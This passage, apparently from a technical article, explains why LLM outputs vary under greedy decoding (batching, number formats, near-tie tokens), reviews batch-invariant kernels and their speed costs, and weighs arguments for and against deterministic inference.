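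An older explanation is that the variation comes from parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, pointing out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times with exactly the same result. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, likewise found that repeating a small Qwen model's greedy computation unchanged altered none of 60 texts. But processing the prompts in batches of four altered 104 of 150 texts, although each had at most 128 tokens.

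The older explanation is still right in some cases. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) traced differences between identical runs to an attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library. The differences disappeared when the researchers switched the kernel off. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also list operations whose order depends on timing, including some that combine results from several GPUs.

### Twelve set-ups and three number formats

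Yuan, Li and colleagues measured how much these effects change benchmark scores in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (June 2025). They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows standard deviations across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, for BF16, FP16 and FP32 in that order. For length, they calculated the standard deviation for each problem and averaged the results.

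| Model | Accuracy (percentage points) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The first two models reason at length, so they have many more chances to reach a near-tie. Their 16-bit scores varied about as much as the randomly sampled scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on the same competition. The standard deviation of 9.15 is slightly above the maximum possible if the answers to the 30 questions were independent. But an estimate from 12 set-ups is uncertain by about a fifth, so the true value may well be lower. Rounding may also help explain why ReasonBENCH scores still varied at a temperature of zero.

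Yuan and colleagues show one of these near-ties. In one set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a score gap of 0.125, which is the spacing between adjacent BF16 values for scores between 16 and 32.

On MATH500, more than 90% of the DeepSeek Qwen model's texts diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet the standard deviation of its BF16 accuracy was only 1.0 percentage point. Many of the texts that diverged must have kept the same result, and over 500 problems, gains and losses largely cancel out.

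FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model's weights in BF16 and convert them to FP32 just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged.

They also claim that rounding adds variance when researchers sample at random, so tests in BF16 may need more runs. The evidence for this is weaker. For averages over 16 sampled runs on AIME, the two reasoning models had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5 points across set-ups in BF16. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points, sampling alone would give these averages a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.75. Rounding seems mainly to keep a fixed seed from reproducing the same draws. Repeating the same draws makes the score steadier, but it doesn't give a better estimate of the model's accuracy.

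### Fixing the order

Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The company's solution was to use batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. This is hardest for attention, where the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. Ordinary kernels determine how many pieces to split this work into, for example four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The new kernel fixes the size of a piece instead, so 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

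The batch-invariant software was slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, soon adopted the idea. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's version was 34% slower than normal on average, and the developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on shared servers, if one request in a batch needs a repeatable result, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. In one test, this cut tokens per second by 56%.

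Newer methods slow generation less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead". *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep most of the fast kernels and make the shape of the batch constant. BlockLock added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few settings through which the batch influences the choice of kernel. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. These are the developers' own measurements, but they suggest that speed will soon be a weak reason to give up repeatable output.

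Even with batch invariance, a model can produce different text on different machines or in different number formats. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, but 49% to 100% of the texts differed between formats, depending on the model and the benchmark.

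### When a different token changes the answer

The 1,000 Feynman texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are correct, and either is enough for someone who only wants to know his birthplace.

Rounding changes the answer only if the near-tie is also a forking token. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) explains that once one token differs, the model has different input, so later tokens can differ without any further numerical error. Numerical noise therefore resamples the reasoning path where the top tokens are almost equally likely, and what happens next depends on the model.

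Measurements also show that outputs tend to diverge where the two leading scores are close. In all 296 first divergences that Khan and Kumar R examined, these scores differed by 0.375 or less, compared with only 10.9% of positions overall. Du and colleagues compared 59 texts that diverged between formats with texts that didn't. The median gap between the two leading scores was about 0.00001 where texts diverged, with 30 exact ties, and 5.9 at comparable points in the other texts. The rounding error accumulated inside the model didn't predict which tokens would change, because it was present everywhere.

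How often the outcome changes depends on the task. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, switching the number format changed whether the answer was correct on 19% of GSM8K problems. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, only 26.2% of the outputs were identical in both formats, but 97.6% of the programs had the same test result. Many of the changes presumably affected only names, comments or layout.

A user can't measure the model's uncertainty or estimate a marginal answer probability by running greedy decoding many times and counting the answers, because rounding noise doesn't choose tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Rounding could reverse the ranking of the two Feynman tokens only if their probabilities were close, so random sampling at a temperature of 1 would have chosen them about equally often. The greedy runs split 992 to 8, which presumably reflects how often the server's load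 led to each rounding.

### A text can repeat without being certain

If a single token decides between the routes in the two-route example, the two tokens' scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. That is slightly more than the largest gap at which Khan and Kumar R saw a reversal. With similar rounding noise, greedy decoding would take route A every time, even on a server without batch-invariant kernels. The user would get X in every run, although its marginal answer probability under sampling is only 0.614.

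A thousand identical greedy texts contain no more information about route B than one does, so the bound for matching samples doesn't apply to them.

Researchers can mistake such repetition for a solid result. *The Latent Bridge* (2026) compares text and internal activations as ways for a slow model to guide a fast one that plays video games. In some games, all 12 greedy episodes were identical, so each method had only one distinct score. Text appeared to do better at Q\*bert and activations at Seaquest, but the methods tied in both games when the researchers sampled the actions.

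Training can also make generated texts more repeatable without making the model more accurate. Sindiramutty trained models to widen the gap between their two likeliest tokens. The share of generated GSM8K texts that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Output can also be repeatable without greedy decoding. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request, which makes random draws repeatable at any temperature. A user could sample answers to a question with 100 different seeds to see what else the model might produce, and reproduce each one later.

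### What repeatable inference is good for

The simplest use of repeatable inference is debugging. If a developer changes the software and the output changes, they can rule out the server's load as the cause. Repeatable inference also helps an auditor confirm that a provider's system produced a recorded answer. Without it, if a replay gives different text, the auditor can't tell whether the provider used another model or the arithmetic was rounded differently. An exact replay doesn't show whether the answer was true or how likely it was.

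The strongest experimental evidence comes from reinforcement learning. A fast serving program typically generates the practice solutions, and a separate training program recomputes their token probabilities to update the model. If the two programs round differently, the model learns from text that a slightly different model generated. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training, but training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched bit for bit. Xin and colleagues also report stable training with matching programs, while the standard version collapsed.

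This shows that small numerical mismatches can ruin training, but it doesn't show that exact agreement is the only fix. Thinking Machines Lab also tried a standard correction, which weights each sample based on how much the two programs' probabilities differ, and that run went smoothly too.

### The argument against relying on it

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argued in *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) that "deterministic inference kills". They say that judging models by one fixed output rewards them for memorising benchmarks, hides abilities that appear only over several attempts, reduces many lines of reasoning to one, and misses rare but dangerous replies. They want developers to aim for stable probabilities and meaning instead of identical text. They accept that exact repetition is useful for debugging, checking software updates and the kind of training described above.

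Their first experiment covers 17 models and four language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They reworded the test items and divided the accuracy on the new versions by the accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

The experiment compares a single answer with a vote over ten, so it can't show that repeatability made the single answer worse. With fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels, the ten-sample vote would also be repeatable, and it would keep any advantage it has. Joshi and colleagues say that batch-invariant kernels promote greedy decoding, but those kernels work equally well with sampling.

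Their objection to drawing conclusions from a single greedy answer is sound, and the identical game episodes illustrate it well, but it doesn't show that repeatable inference itself does harm. To test that, researchers would have to run the same sampled votes on ordinary and batch-invariant kernels. There is little reason to expect a difference in accuracy, since both would sample from almost exactly the same probabilities.
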